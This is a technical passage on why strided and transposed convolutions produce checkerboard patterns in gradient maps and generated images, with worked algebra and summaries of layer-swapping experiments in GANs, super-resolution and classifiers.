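Even overlap can also produce a pattern. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), who study gradient maps at the hidden layers of classifiers, give a minimal example. They convolve a 16 × 16 image of ones at stride 2 with the 2 × 2 kernel whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), add up the outputs, and compute the gradient of the total. The kernel positions lie side by side, so every pixel has an overlap count of 1. But in each 2 × 2 cell, three pixels have a gradient of 1 and the fourth has −1:

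```
1   1   1   1
1  -1   1  -1
1   1   1   1
1  -1   1  -1
```

This result does not depend on using an image of ones, because the layer is linear. Odena and colleagues also observed that trained generators with even overlap often learned kernels that produced a pattern, though a milder one.

### The equal-sum condition

What decides the matter for a constant upstream gradient is the sum of the taps that reach each pixel. Suppose every upstream value equals c. The general formula for the gradient becomes

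∂S/∂x(i) = c · Σ over n of w(i + p − sn).

As n runs through the whole numbers, the index i + p − sn takes every value that leaves the same remainder as i + p when divided by s. The sum therefore contains all the taps of one phase and no others. Write W(r) for w(r) + w(r + s) + w(r + 2s) and so on, up to the end of the kernel. Away from the ends of the image, each pixel's gradient is c times the W of its phase. So for any nonzero c, the gradient is flat exactly when

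W(0) = W(1) = … = W(s − 1).

In two dimensions, a phase consists of a row remainder and a column remainder, and all s² sums have to agree.

Small kernels can satisfy this condition in only a few ways. If the kernel is narrower than the stride, some phase has no taps and a sum of zero, so a 1 × 1 kernel at stride 2 produces a pattern unless its only weight is zero. If the kernel is exactly as wide as the stride, each phase has one tap, and all the taps must be equal. A 16 × 16 patch kernel at stride 16 would need 256 identical weights, so it could only measure the average brightness of its patch. A 3 × 3 kernel at stride 2 has nine taps and must satisfy three equations, leaving six weights free. Random starting weights almost never satisfy these equations exactly. Odena and colleagues describe the condition as a significant restriction on the filters a network can learn.

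Real layers have several output channels, whose contributions to the gradient add. Suppose one channel has the kernel (1, 1, 1) and another has (0, 1, 0). If both upstream values are 1, the two channels together act like a single kernel (1, 2, 1), and the gradient is flat. If the second channel's upstream value is 2, the combined kernel is (1, 3, 1) and the gradient alternates between 2 and 3. The patterns from different channels can therefore cancel for one score but not for another. The gradient is flat for all combinations of constant upstream values only if every kernel satisfies the condition separately.

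The condition was known before its use in neural networks and comes from multirate signal processing, the branch of engineering that deals with changes in a signal's sampling rate. Engineers in this field often raise the rate by inserting zeros and then applying a filter, which is how one computes a transposed convolution. In *Multidimensional Multirate Filter and Filter Bank without Checkerboard Effect*, Harada, Muramatsu and Kiya (1998) attribute the "checkerboard effect" to the periodic way such a system treats successive samples.

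In *Super-Resolution Using Convolutional Neural Networks Without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2018) apply the condition to networks that enlarge photographs. They split the filter into one smaller filter per phase and feed in a signal that jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. After the jump, the output of each small filter settles at the sum of its taps. If the sums are equal, the interleaved output is constant. Otherwise, it cycles through the different sums. Some enlarging layers also have a separate bias for each phase, and these biases must be equal as well. A gradient contains no biases, so only the tap sums matter there. Their *Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts* extends the condition to the gradients of classifiers.

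Geometers also found this condition, while studying subdivision schemes. A subdivision scheme draws a smooth curve by starting with a few points and repeatedly computing a finer set from them, using the same formula as a transposed convolution at stride 2. According to *Improving the convergence analysis of linear subdivision schemes* (2024), a scheme can converge to a curve only if its even taps sum to 1 and its odd taps also sum to 1. Otherwise, neighbouring points would keep alternating between two values however fine the grid became.

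### The box filter inside every flat kernel

In one dimension, a kernel has equal phase sums exactly when it is the convolution of a box filter (s ones in a row) with some kernel v.

Convolving v with the box filter gives a kernel with equal phase sums. The convolution spreads each entry of v over s consecutive taps, one from each phase, so each entry adds the same amount to every phase sum.

For the other direction, suppose the phase sums are equal and try to construct v. The box filter must turn v into w, so each tap has to satisfy

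w(a) = v(a) + v(a − 1) + … + v(a − s + 1).

Subtracting the same equation for a − 1 leaves only two entries of v, which gives a rule for computing v from left to right, starting from zeros:

v(a) = v(a − s) + w(a) − w(a − 1).

This always produces a list that satisfies the equation, but the list might never end. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that beyond the end of the kernel, v(a) is the full sum of one phase minus the full sum of the phase before it. If all phase sums are equal, these differences are zero, so v is a finite kernel with k − s + 1 taps.

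For (1, 2, 1) at stride 2, the rule gives 1, 1, followed by zeros, so v = (1, 1). Convolving (1, 1) with itself gives (1, 2, 1), as required. For (1, 1, 1), the rule gives 1, 0, and then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so no finite v exists. A kernel that doesn't look smooth can still pass: (5, 4, −1) is the convolution of (1, 1) with (5, −1), and both of its phase sums are 4.

In two dimensions, an s × s box filter still guarantees a flat gradient, but a gradient can be flat without one. *Multidimensional Filter Banks Without Checkerboard Effects* (Harada and Kiya, 1997) shows that the exact condition for one dimension is sufficient but not necessary in several dimensions. Kinoshita and Kiya later contradict this result by stating that a two-dimensional kernel avoids the pattern only if it contains the box filter.

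A counterexample at stride 2 follows from Charina, Conti and colleagues (2010), in *Scalar Multivariate Subdivision Schemes and Box Splines*:

```
0  1
1  1
1  0
```

The first and third rows add up to (1, 1), and the middle row is also (1, 1), so all four phase sums are 1. If the 2 × 2 box filter were a factor of the kernel, the other factor would be a single column of two numbers, and the two entries in each row of the kernel would be equal. The entries in the first row, (0, 1), are not equal, so the box filter is not a factor. The four ones form a slanted Tetris piece, and copies of it placed two pixels apart in both directions cover every pixel exactly once, as square tiles do.

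Charina and colleagues prove that the 2 × 2 square and two such slanted pieces are enough to build every flat kernel at stride 2. Any kernel with equal phase sums is a sum of up to three parts, each of which is one of these shapes convolved with some other kernel. A flat 3 × 3 kernel has six free numbers, but only four if it must contain the box filter as a factor, because the other factor is then a 2 × 2 kernel. Designers can still use the box filter safely, but finding no box filter in a trained kernel does not prove that the kernel produces a checkerboard pattern.

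### The same condition in terms of frequency

At stride 2, the backward pass inserts zeros that turn a constant upstream gradient of 1, 1, 1, 1, … into 1, 0, 1, 0, …. This is the sum of a constant 0.5 and the stripe 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, …, which is the finest stripe the grid can hold. The kernel has to remove this stripe, and that is the box filter's role.

At stride s, zero insertion makes s copies of the upstream gradient's spectrum (the strengths of all its frequencies), centred at 0, 1/s, 2/s and so on, up to (s − 1)/s cycles per pixel. Convolving with the kernel multiplies each frequency f by the kernel's response,

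H(f) = Σ over a of w(a)·e^(−2πifa),

where i is the square root of −1. At half a cycle per pixel, the exponential alternates between 1 and −1, so the response is the sum of the even taps minus the sum of the odd taps. For (1, 1, 1) it is 2 − 1 = 1, while the response to a constant is 3. The gradient is therefore 0.5 · 3 plus or minus 0.5 · 1, which gives the familiar 2 and 1.

A box filter of width s has magnitude response |sin(πsf)/sin(πf)|, which is zero at 1/s, 2/s and every other copy centre except 0. Inserting zeros into a constant upstream gradient puts its entire spectrum at the copy centres, so a kernel that has the box filter as a convolution factor leaves only the constant component.

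The zeros of the kernel's response also explain the difference between one and two dimensions. At stride 2, a two-dimensional kernel must have zero response to the finest stripes along the rows, the finest stripes along the columns, and the finest true checkerboard. The 2 × 2 box filter covers these three points with two lines of zeros, one for each direction. The slanted pieces replace one of these lines with a diagonal, and the resulting pair still passes through all three points.

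Shifting and scaling the values of a gradient map cannot remove an unwanted frequency. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* cites zero insertion as one reason for normalizing the backward signal between stages of the network. The method subtracts each map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The paper proves that this multiplies all differences within a map by the same factor. A map with the values 2, 1, 2, 1 becomes 1, −1, 1, −1 after the first two steps, so the pattern remains. Any reduction has to come from mixing several channels further down, where their patterns may cancel.

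### When the upstream gradient varies

Upstream gradients in a working network are rarely constant, because ReLUs zero them at some positions and different parts of the image affect the score differently. If only one upstream value is nonzero, the gradient is a single copy of the kernel. A periodic pattern appears only when upstream values are similar over several neighbouring positions.

If the upstream gradient varies slowly, the copies of its spectrum have some width, and a kernel whose frequency response is zero only at their centres lets a little through. For example, with the upstream gradient 0, 1, 2, 3 at stride 2, the box filter (1, 1) repeats each value and gives the staircase 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Away from the ends, the kernel (1, 2, 1)/2 gives the straight line 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3.

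The second kernel does better because it contains the box filter twice, so its response stays close to zero over a wider band around the copy centre. If an upstream gradient rises and falls once every ten values, the unwanted copy is 16% as strong as the original after one box filter and 2.5% after two. Kinoshita and Kiya use this to build a family of fixed filters by convolving the box filter with itself a chosen number of times. Charina and colleagues treat the general case, in which smoother results require the kernel's response and its slope and higher derivatives to be zero at the copy centres.

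Some kernels pass the test for a constant upstream gradient and fail as soon as it varies. The edge-detecting kernel from the first section, with three rows of (−1, 0, 1), is one of them. All of its phase sums at stride 2 are zero, so a constant upstream gradient produces a flat zero. Now let the upstream gradient increase by 1 from each column to the next. Along a row, the gradient alternates between −1 and 0, and the uneven overlap of the rows multiplies this by 2 and 1 in turn:

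```
-2  0  -2  0
-1  0  -1  0
-2  0  -2  0
-1  0  -1  0
```

The equal-sum condition held only because the left and right columns of the kernel cancelled.

If the upstream gradient behaves like random noise, with independent values that average zero and have the same spread, the variance of the gradient at each pixel is proportional to the sum of the squared taps of that pixel's phase. For the box filter (1, 1), both sums are 1. For (1, 2, 1), the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 at even pixels and 4 at odd ones, so the typical gradient is about 1.4 times as large at odd pixels. The smoother kernel therefore does worse than the box filter here, although it did better on the ramp. The alternation averages out over many such gradients, but it remains in the average of their absolute values, and gradient images often display absolute values.

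Engineers call a signal cyclostationary if its statistics repeat with a fixed period, as they do here. *Effects of Multirate Systems on the Statistical Properties of Random Signals* (Sathe and Vaidyanathan, 1993) analyses how interpolators, filters and samplers change the statistics of random signals.

### Several strided layers in a row

With more than one strided layer, the uneven output of one backward step becomes the upstream gradient of the next. Suppose two layers both have the kernel (1, 1, 1) and a stride of 2, and the gradient arriving from above is constant. The layer further from the image turns 1, 1, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2, 1. In the layer nearer the image, each even pixel receives the sum of two neighbouring values, which is always 3. Each odd pixel receives a single value, 2 or 1 in turn. The result is

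3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1,

which repeats every four pixels.

We can check this with the equal-sum condition, because two strided convolutions without a nonlinear step between them act as one convolution with a larger kernel and a stride of 4. To find the combined kernel, insert zeros between the taps of the second layer's kernel and convolve the result with the first layer's kernel:

(1, 0, 1, 0, 1) * (1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1).

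Its four phase sums are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1. *Improving the convergence analysis of linear subdivision schemes* contains the same rule for any number of steps, with the spacing of the zeros doubling at each step.

The unevenness grows with depth. A third layer of the same kind gives 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, with a period of 8. After a fourth, the values range from 1 to 8 and repeat every 16 pixels, so in two dimensions the largest value is 64 times the smallest. Kinoshita and Kiya's small classifier has four 3 × 3 layers at stride 2 in a row, but it would reach a ratio of 64 only if all taps were equal and no ReLU blocked any of the gradient. With random signs, the typical magnitudes would differ by a factor of 8.

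Each strided layer must be corrected separately. If the layer nearest the image has the flat kernel (1, 2, 1) and the next one has (1, 1, 1), the result is 3, 4, 3, 2. The coarse pattern remains because the layer nearest the image receives 2, 1, 2, 1 from the deeper layer, and its kernel removes only the stripe that its own zero insertion creates. If the two kernels are swapped, the result is 4, 2, 4, 2, which has only the fine pattern.

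Convolutions with a stride of 1 have no phases and create no pattern, but they can weaken one they receive from another layer. Applied to 2, 1, 2, 1, the kernel (1, 1) gives a uniform 3, while (1, 1, 1) gives 5, 4, 5, 4, which reduces the ratio of high to low values from 2 to 1.25. Odena and colleagues report that stride-1 layers at the end of a generator dampen the pattern, though some of it can remain. They also note that successive strided layers could in principle cancel each other's patterns but often compound them.

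### Why the two standard remedies are the same operation

To remedy the checkerboard pattern in a generator, designers can replace a transposed convolution with resize-convolution, which enlarges the feature map by interpolation and then applies a stride-1 convolution. In a classifier, they can replace a strided convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by average pooling. The backward pass through these two layers is itself a resize-convolution.

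The simplest way to enlarge a map is nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each value into an s × s square. This is equivalent to inserting zeros and then applying an s × s box filter. *Rapid Exact Signal Scanning with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* expresses the interpolation as a transposed convolution, under the name "zero-order hold". If a stride-1 convolution with kernel v follows, the two steps together are a transposed convolution whose kernel is the box filter convolved with v. This kernel satisfies the equal-sum condition for any v.

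Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values instead of copying them, but its kernel also contains the box filter. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) implements it as a transposed convolution with fixed weights. For upsampling by a factor of 2, the usual one-dimensional kernel is (1, 3, 3, 1)/4, which is the box filter (1, 1) convolved with (1, 2, 1)/4.

Resize-convolution pays for this guarantee with some flexibility. Doubling a one-dimensional map and then convolving it with (v₀, v₁, v₂) is a transposed convolution with the four taps

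(v₀, v₀ + v₁, v₁ + v₂, v₂).

An ordinary transposed convolution has four independent taps, while this one has four taps determined by only three weights. In two dimensions, nine weights determine all 16 taps of a 4 × 4 kernel. Odena and colleagues call this implicit weight-tying that discourages fine patterns.

For the classifier, let C be the matrix of the stride-1 convolution and P that of average pooling. The forward pass computes PCx, so the gradient is

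(PC)ᵀg = CᵀPᵀg.

The backward pass applies Pᵀ first. In average pooling, every tap of the s × s kernel equals 1/s² (*LEAN*, 2020), so Pᵀ divides each upstream value by s² and copies it into an s × s square. This is nearest-neighbour enlargement, scaled by 1/s². *A Priori Generalizability Estimate for a CNN* (2025) proves the corresponding result for sum pooling, which needs no division. The backward pass then applies Cᵀ, a stride-1 convolution with the rotated kernel. The result is a resize-convolution of the upstream gradient, divided by s².

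The kernel (1, 2, 3) from the seven-pixel example shows the effect on a row of eight pixels. A stride-1 convolution gives six values, and averaging them in pairs gives three outputs. In the backward pass, the upstream gradient (1, 1, 1) becomes six values of 0.5, and the transposed stride-1 convolution turns these into

(0.5, 1.5, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2.5, 1.5).

The strided layer's 4, 2, 4, 2 has become a flat 3 away from the ends.

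Kinoshita and Kiya place a fixed box filter before the strided convolution instead of pooling after a stride-1 convolution. The order of two stride-1 convolutions does not affect the result, except near the borders, so the two designs are equivalent up to scale unless something nonlinear comes between the filters. If there is a ReLU between the convolution and the pooling, the enlarged gradient passes through it before reaching the convolution, and the ReLU can make the gradient uneven again. But this unevenness depends on where the feature map is positive in each image, whereas a strided kernel with unequal phase sums gives more weight to the same phases in every image.

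Pooling also changes what the layer computes. For the input (1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the strided layer outputs 7, 5 and 1, while the pooled layer outputs 5.5, 3.5 and 0.5. Both gradients are exact, the flat one for the pooled layer and the alternating one for the strided layer.

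## Experiments that swap one layer and look for the pattern

The algebra shows what a given kernel does to a given upstream gradient, but a trained network contains thousands of kernels, whose patterns might cancel or compound. To test this, researchers replace one kind of layer with another, keep the rest of the network the same and compare the resulting images. Most have studied generators, in which the transposed convolution runs forwards and its output is the image. Their results only partly apply to gradients, because a generator's training can penalize an uneven image, but a classifier's usual training doesn't penalize an uneven gradient.

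### Replacing transposed convolution in a generator

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* compares three versions of the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator and a discriminator against each other. The first version used transposed convolution in its last two layers and resize-convolution in the others, and its images contained patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. When only the last layer used transposed convolution, the four-pixel pattern disappeared and the two-pixel pattern remained. When every layer used resize-convolution, the images had no visible pattern.

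This fits the algebra for stride 2. The last layer creates a two-pixel pattern of its own and stretches the previous layer's two-pixel pattern to four pixels.

Odena and colleagues then repeated the comparison before training, with random weights in all three generators. The two with transposed convolution already produced their patterns and the third produced none, so adversarial training can't be the only cause. Random kernels almost never have equal phase sums, while a resize-convolution has them whatever its weights are.

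The other test used style transfer, in which a network redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. This network has a different training objective and no discriminator, but it also produced a heavy checkerboard pattern with transposed convolution and none with resize-convolution.

All of these tests used nearest-neighbour interpolation for the resizing step. Odena and colleagues had difficulty making bilinear interpolation work. They suggested that their other training settings, which they had tuned for transposed convolution, may have happened to suit nearest-neighbour interpolation better, or that bilinear interpolation may suppress fine detail too strongly.

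They judged all these images by eye and published samples, but no measurements of how strong the pattern was or how much detail the replacement layer lost. A strong pattern that vanishes when one layer changes is convincing evidence of a cause, and the results from untrained generators strengthen it. But visual inspection can miss a faint pattern and is unreliable for judging a slight loss of sharpness.

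### Sub-pixel convolution and its starting weights

Resize-convolution has fewer independent weights than a transposed convolution of the same size, so designers have looked for a layer that avoids the pattern without this restriction. One candidate is the form of sub-pixel convolution that works entirely on the small map. To double the width and height, it calculates four values at each position and arranges them in a 2 × 2 square. *Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution* (Aitken, Ledig and colleagues, 2017) shows that this layer still produces a checkerboard pattern at the start of training, even though its overlap is always even. A separate set of kernels computes each of the four values, and the sets start with unrelated random weights, so neighbouring pixels receive unrelated results from the same input.

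To fix this, they draw random weights for one set and copy them to the other three. All four values in each square are then equal, so the untrained layer acts like a convolution followed by nearest-neighbour enlargement. In one dimension, if both phases have the kernel (a, b), the combined kernel is (a, a, b, b). This is the box filter (1, 1) convolved with (a, 0, b), so it satisfies the equal-sum condition.

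Aitken and colleagues tested the idea on super-resolution, which reconstructs a sharp photograph from a shrunken copy. They trained three networks that differed only in the last layer or its starting weights. The sub-pixel layers had 64 input channels, 12 output channels and 5 × 5 kernels, or 19,200 weights. The resize-convolution had 3 output channels and only 4,800 weights, but it needed the same amount of computation because it worked on a map with four times as many positions.

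After 8 million training steps, resize-convolution had a substantially higher error than ordinary sub-pixel convolution on 200 test photographs. The sub-pixel layer with copied weights learned faster than the ordinary one and reached the lowest error of the three. The higher error of resize-convolution here therefore came from its permanent restriction rather than from avoiding the pattern at the start.

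Copying the weights makes the phase sums equal at the start, but training can make them unequal. The kernels with copied weights looked smoother than the randomly initialized ones for the first 2 million steps, but by the end the kernels of all three networks looked similar. Aitken and colleagues therefore describe the layer as free of the pattern immediately after initialization.

They also trained with a simple pixel-by-pixel error. They warn that if another network with strided or pooling layers calculates the error, its gradients can bring the pattern back, and they leave that problem open.

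Designers still take precautions against the checkerboard pattern. *VFM-VAE* (2025) describes a network that compresses images into codes and reconstructs them. Its enlarging module uses the sub-pixel rearrangement and then applies a fixed Gaussian blur to suppress the pattern.

### What remains in the spectrum

Later studies measured the spectra of generated images, usually averaging them over many images and often over all directions. In photographs, spectral strength falls steadily towards the highest frequencies. A checkerboard pattern makes the spectrum too strong at those frequencies, and blur makes it too weak.

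In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) built a small network that halves the size of a photograph and then restores it with one enlarging layer. Transposed convolution added a large amount of high-frequency noise. Interpolation followed by convolution left too little high-frequency content, and the restored picture was visibly blurred. Some of this blur may come from the task, since halving a photograph discards its finest detail.

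Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung changed only the last enlarging layer in a much larger comparison, *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021). They trained three kinds of GAN on 128 × 128 pictures of faces and tried 13 versions of that layer in each. One was the original transposed convolution with a 4 × 4 kernel. The other twelve combined zero insertion, nearest-neighbour interpolation or bilinear interpolation with different kernel sizes and numbers of convolutions.

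All 15 GANs that used zero insertion had a distorted spectrum in the top quarter of frequencies. Of the 24 that used interpolation, 22 roughly matched real photographs in that range. Larger kernels and extra convolutions after zero insertion could in principle have learned to correct the distortion, but they did not.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues judged the match from the curves, without a numerical threshold, and looked only at the finest frequencies. A four-pixel pattern lies mostly at lower frequencies, so transposed convolutions in the earlier layers could have left one that this comparison did not detect. The outcome also differed in one of their further tests, on StarGAN, a network that alters attributes of a face such as hair colour. There, bilinear interpolation removed the distortion but nearest-neighbour interpolation did not.

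They also measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images by the features that a classifier extracts from them. Lower scores are better. With one 5 × 5 convolution in the last step, zero insertion scored 69, 60 and 48 on the three GANs, nearest-neighbour interpolation scored 88, 71 and 49, and bilinear interpolation scored 85, 79 and 52. Zero insertion had the lowest score in 11 of the 12 comparisons with the same kernel size and number of convolutions. The layer that always distorted the spectrum usually gave the best FID, so neither measure can replace the other.

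A pattern can also disappear from view but remain detectable in the image's statistics. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, trained three versions of the generator StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms. One enlarged its maps by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each value. The other two followed the copying with a blur, either (1, 2, 1) or the wider (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). The researchers then trained a linear classifier to distinguish generated images from real ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time, using either the pixels or the strengths of the frequencies.

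| Enlarging method | Accuracy from pixels | Accuracy from frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Bilinear (1, 2, 1) | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Binomial (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 52.6% | 84.2% |

With the widest blur, the linear classifier could learn almost nothing from the pixels, but it still classified most of the images correctly from their frequencies. A second classifier, built to use as few frequencies as possible, still relied on a grid-like set of them. A small nonlinear network reached 100% accuracy on the frequency data of all three versions.

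The three methods contain the box filter one, three and five times, counting the copying step. Because a generator's feature maps vary, the additional box filters weaken the unwanted copies of the spectrum but do not remove them. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) likewise found that nearest-neighbour interpolation reduced the traces without eliminating them, and warned that a stronger low-pass filter might make the image too blurry.

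*dCoNNear* (2025), a study of networks for hearing aids and models of the ear, compares transposed convolution, sub-pixel convolution and nearest-neighbour interpolation on constant and varying sound input. When the input jumped from one constant level to another, the first two methods produced spurious peaks, while interpolation produced no obvious ones. When the input was a pure tone, all three added spurious frequencies.

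*Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) describes how interpolation weakens frequencies that should pass and also lets through some of the mirrored copies that it should block. For images, *Fourier-Guided Attention Upsampling for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) tested three upsampling methods in the same network with the same training: interpolation with convolution, sub-pixel convolution and transposed convolution. The spectra of all three contained repeated patterns.

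### What resize-convolution costs in fine detail

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, measured the loss of detail in a generator trained without a discriminator. They trained it to reproduce ten 64 × 64 images, each from its own random code. The generator only had to memorize ten images, so any frequency it failed to reproduce pointed to a limitation of its layers or of the error measure. Some of the images were faces, and others were artificial textures with equal amounts of coarse and very fine variation.

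The table lists peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. This ratio measures how closely the output matches the target, and an increase of ten decibels means the squared error is a tenth as large.

| Enlarging method | Artificial textures | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour interpolation | 30.7 | 40.9 |
| Zero insertion | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Sub-pixel rearrangement | 38.6 | 42.3 |

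On faces, nearest-neighbour interpolation had about 40% more squared error than zero insertion. On the fine textures, it had about six times the error of zero insertion, and bilinear interpolation had more than fifty times. The generator with bilinear interpolation had trouble with the fine component throughout training, and the one with nearest-neighbour interpolation learned it late. This supports Odena and colleagues' suspicion that bilinear interpolation resists fine detail too strongly.

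Zero insertion and sub-pixel rearrangement reproduced both components equally fast but added an excess at the highest frequency. Schwarz and colleagues removed this excess by adding a penalty for errors in the logarithm of the spectrum. The penalty helped much less with bilinear interpolation.

The kernels after a zero-insertion step can learn to avoid the pattern if they are large enough and the training objective is sensitive to it. In an experiment by Durall and colleagues, even a heavily weighted penalty failed with one or three 3 × 3 convolutions, but three 5 × 5 convolutions greatly reduced the distortion.

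The loss of detail matters less for ordinary photographs, which contain little at the highest frequencies. When Schwarz and colleagues trained full GANs with an additional discriminator applied to the spectrum, nearest-neighbour interpolation had the best FID of the four methods on both datasets. On faces it scored 31.0, against 34.9 to 36.3 for the others. Chandrasegaran and colleagues got better scores with zero insertion, but they used no such discriminator and changed only the last enlarging layer.

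For pictures that people will look at, resize-convolution usually removes the checkerboard pattern with a modest loss of sharpness. The loss could be more serious for gradient images, which contain a lot of fine variation. A layer that smooths the gradient would weaken any of this variation that reflects what the network has learned.

### Changing the stride of a discriminator

The backward pass also affects generators, because they learn from gradients that pass back through the discriminator to the pixels of the generated image, and from there into the generator. Odena and colleagues tested whether a strided discriminator could cause checkerboard patterns in this way, using a generator whose own layers neither encouraged nor suppressed them. With a stride of 2 in the first layer of the discriminator, the generated images had a strong two-pixel pattern. With an ordinary convolution in that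 layer, the pattern was very mild.

Here too, they compared samples by eye and reported that the effect occurs "in some cases". The uneven gradient is a plausible cause, since it acts more strongly on some pixels than on their neighbours at every training step.

But the stride also changes what the discriminator can detect. At stride 2, the kernel always starts at the same point in the repeating stripe 0, 1, 0, 1, so the output is the same everywhere and can resemble a change in overall brightness. At stride 1, the output generally alternates. The strided discriminator may therefore have been worse at detecting the pattern as well as more likely to cause it.

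Schwarz and colleagues removed the generator and adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, using gradients from a discriminator that was learning at the same time to distinguish them from ten real images. This is close to feature visualization, except that the discriminator keeps changing and the results can be compared with the real images.

On faces, the result was 25.5 decibels with a discriminator that used strided convolution, 25.4 with one that used average pooling and 24.2 with one that blurred before average pooling. It was 28.1 with a discriminator that had no convolutions or downsampling. On the artificial textures, the same four discriminators gave 23.3, 16.3, 23.3 and 26.2 decibels, in that order. All three convolutional discriminators left visible errors in the images.

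Average pooling gives each pixel in a cell an equal share of the gradient, yet it did no better than a strided convolution on faces and much worse on the textures. A more even gradient, then, isn't necessarily more useful. Averaging discards fine variation in the forward pass, which leaves the discriminator little information for correcting it. The decibel figures include every kind of error, so they don't show whether average pooling removed the checkerboard pattern.

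### Strided convolution or max pooling

Classifiers shrink their feature maps by pooling as well as by strided convolution. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the fine noise in gradients to max pooling. They examined the gradient at successive layers as it passed backward through two classifiers, ResNet50V2 and VGG16. For each layer, they averaged the gradient's spectrum over all directions and fitted a straight line to it. A steep downward slope means the gradient is mostly smooth, while a slope near zero means it contains a lot of fine variation.

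In ResNet50V2, fine variation jumped at each downsampling step and stayed about the same in the layers between. An untrained copy of the network behaved similarly, so the jumps come from the architecture, not from training. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling, the jumps became much smaller and the checkerboard pattern in the gradient faded. They concluded that max pooling plays a crucial role.

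However, the ResNet experiment doesn't support this conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, the average-pooled version replaced the strided convolutions as well as the max pooling, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Some excess at high frequencies remained after the replacement, and the appendix suggests striding as a possible cause.

The layers that the paper calls max pooling pose a further problem. The network and its layers have the same names as in Keras, a widely used neural network library, whose source code shows what these layers do. ResNet50V2 begins with a 7 × 7 convolution at stride 2, followed by a true max pooling layer with a 3 × 3 window. The other three downsampling steps are inside residual blocks, where the data take two routes. One goes through several convolutions, including a 3 × 3 convolution at stride 2. The other is a shortcut, on which the code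 calls `MaxPooling2D(1, strides=stride)`.

The 1 is the window width, and the maximum of a single value is that value. With a stride of 2, the layer therefore only subsamples, keeping every second value in each direction. Average pooling with a window of 1 would do the same. The newer Keras 3 code contains the same call.

In the backward pass, the shortcut therefore acts like the 1 × 1 kernel at stride 2 in ResNet-18 and sends no gradient to three pixels in four. This pattern depends on neither the image nor the learned weights. As in ResNet-18, the 3 × 3 convolution beside it reaches those three pixels through more taps than the fourth, so its gradient might partly even out the sum, but it would have to do so for every upstream gradient. A fixed shortcut would also explain why training made so little difference. The jumps between the blocks of ResNet50V2 are therefore evidence about subsampling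 and strided convolution, and only the single pooling layer near the input can provide evidence about taking a maximum.

VGG16 is a cleaner test because all of its convolutions have a stride of 1 and only its 2 × 2 max pooling layers shrink the feature maps. Muzellec and colleagues found that the gradient just after each max pooling layer in the backward pass had more high-frequency power than the gradient after the convolutions. With average pooling it had less. A checkerboard pattern was visible with max pooling in both the trained and the untrained network, but not with average pooling. The convolutions between pooling layers also smoothed the gradient somewhat.

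So max pooling does add fine variation to a gradient, but it need not add the same kind as a strided convolution. Suppose a one-dimensional layer receives the upstream gradient 1, 1, 1, 1. Subsampling always puts the ones in the same phase, whereas max pooling puts each one wherever the larger value of the pair was:

```
subsampling     1 0  1 0  1 0  1 0
max pooling     1 0  0 1  1 0  0 1
```

Both rows contain four ones and four zeros, so they have the same total power. But all four ones in the first row are in even places, compared with only two in the second. If the maximum falls on each place equally often, averaging over many images removes the unevenness of max pooling but not that of subsampling.

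The distinction is less sharp in a single image. Where a feature map rises steadily in one direction, the maximum falls in the same corner of many neighbouring windows, so max pooling also produces a regular grid. The slope of a spectrum averaged over all directions cannot distinguish a fixed grid from irregular fine noise. The VGG16 result therefore doesn't show how much of the added variation is strictly a checkerboard pattern.

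Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of the max pooling layers in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1 added less fine variation than a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 made little further difference. Taking maxima therefore doesn't account for the whole effect, and skipping positions contributes to it. But changing the stride also changes the size of every later map, and Muzellec and colleagues caution that slopes from maps of different sizes are not comparable. The weights had also been trained with a stride of 2.

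*Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) reports the opposite swap. Its networks classify small photographs and reconstruct them from internal values. Removing max pooling and raising the stride of the convolutions from 1 to 2 eliminated the checkerboard pattern from the reconstructions and lowered the reconstruction error, but the main model's classification accuracy fell by roughly 25%, to 62%. This is weak evidence about gradients, because a reconstruction is not a gradient image and the modified networks also went through more computation steps per image during training. It does show that strided convolution doesn't always make the pattern worse than max pooling does.

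### A fixed filter before each strided layer

Kinoshita and Kiya made a narrower change, keeping the strided convolutions and putting their fixed box filter in front of each one. To check the filter's effect on the gradient, they sent a step, a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, backwards through the second convolution of a small classifier. Without the filter, the result had a checkerboard pattern. With the filter, it was flat on both sides of the jump. This outcome follows from the algebra, so the test mainly confirms that the filter was in the right place.

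They also trained GANs on about 200,000 face images, with the filter in both the generator and the discriminator. The pattern faded in the generated samples, and filters that contained the box filter two or three times gave sharper faces than the plain one. They again judged the results by eye. Because they changed both networks together, the improvement could come from the forward pass of the generator, the backward pass of the discriminator, or both.

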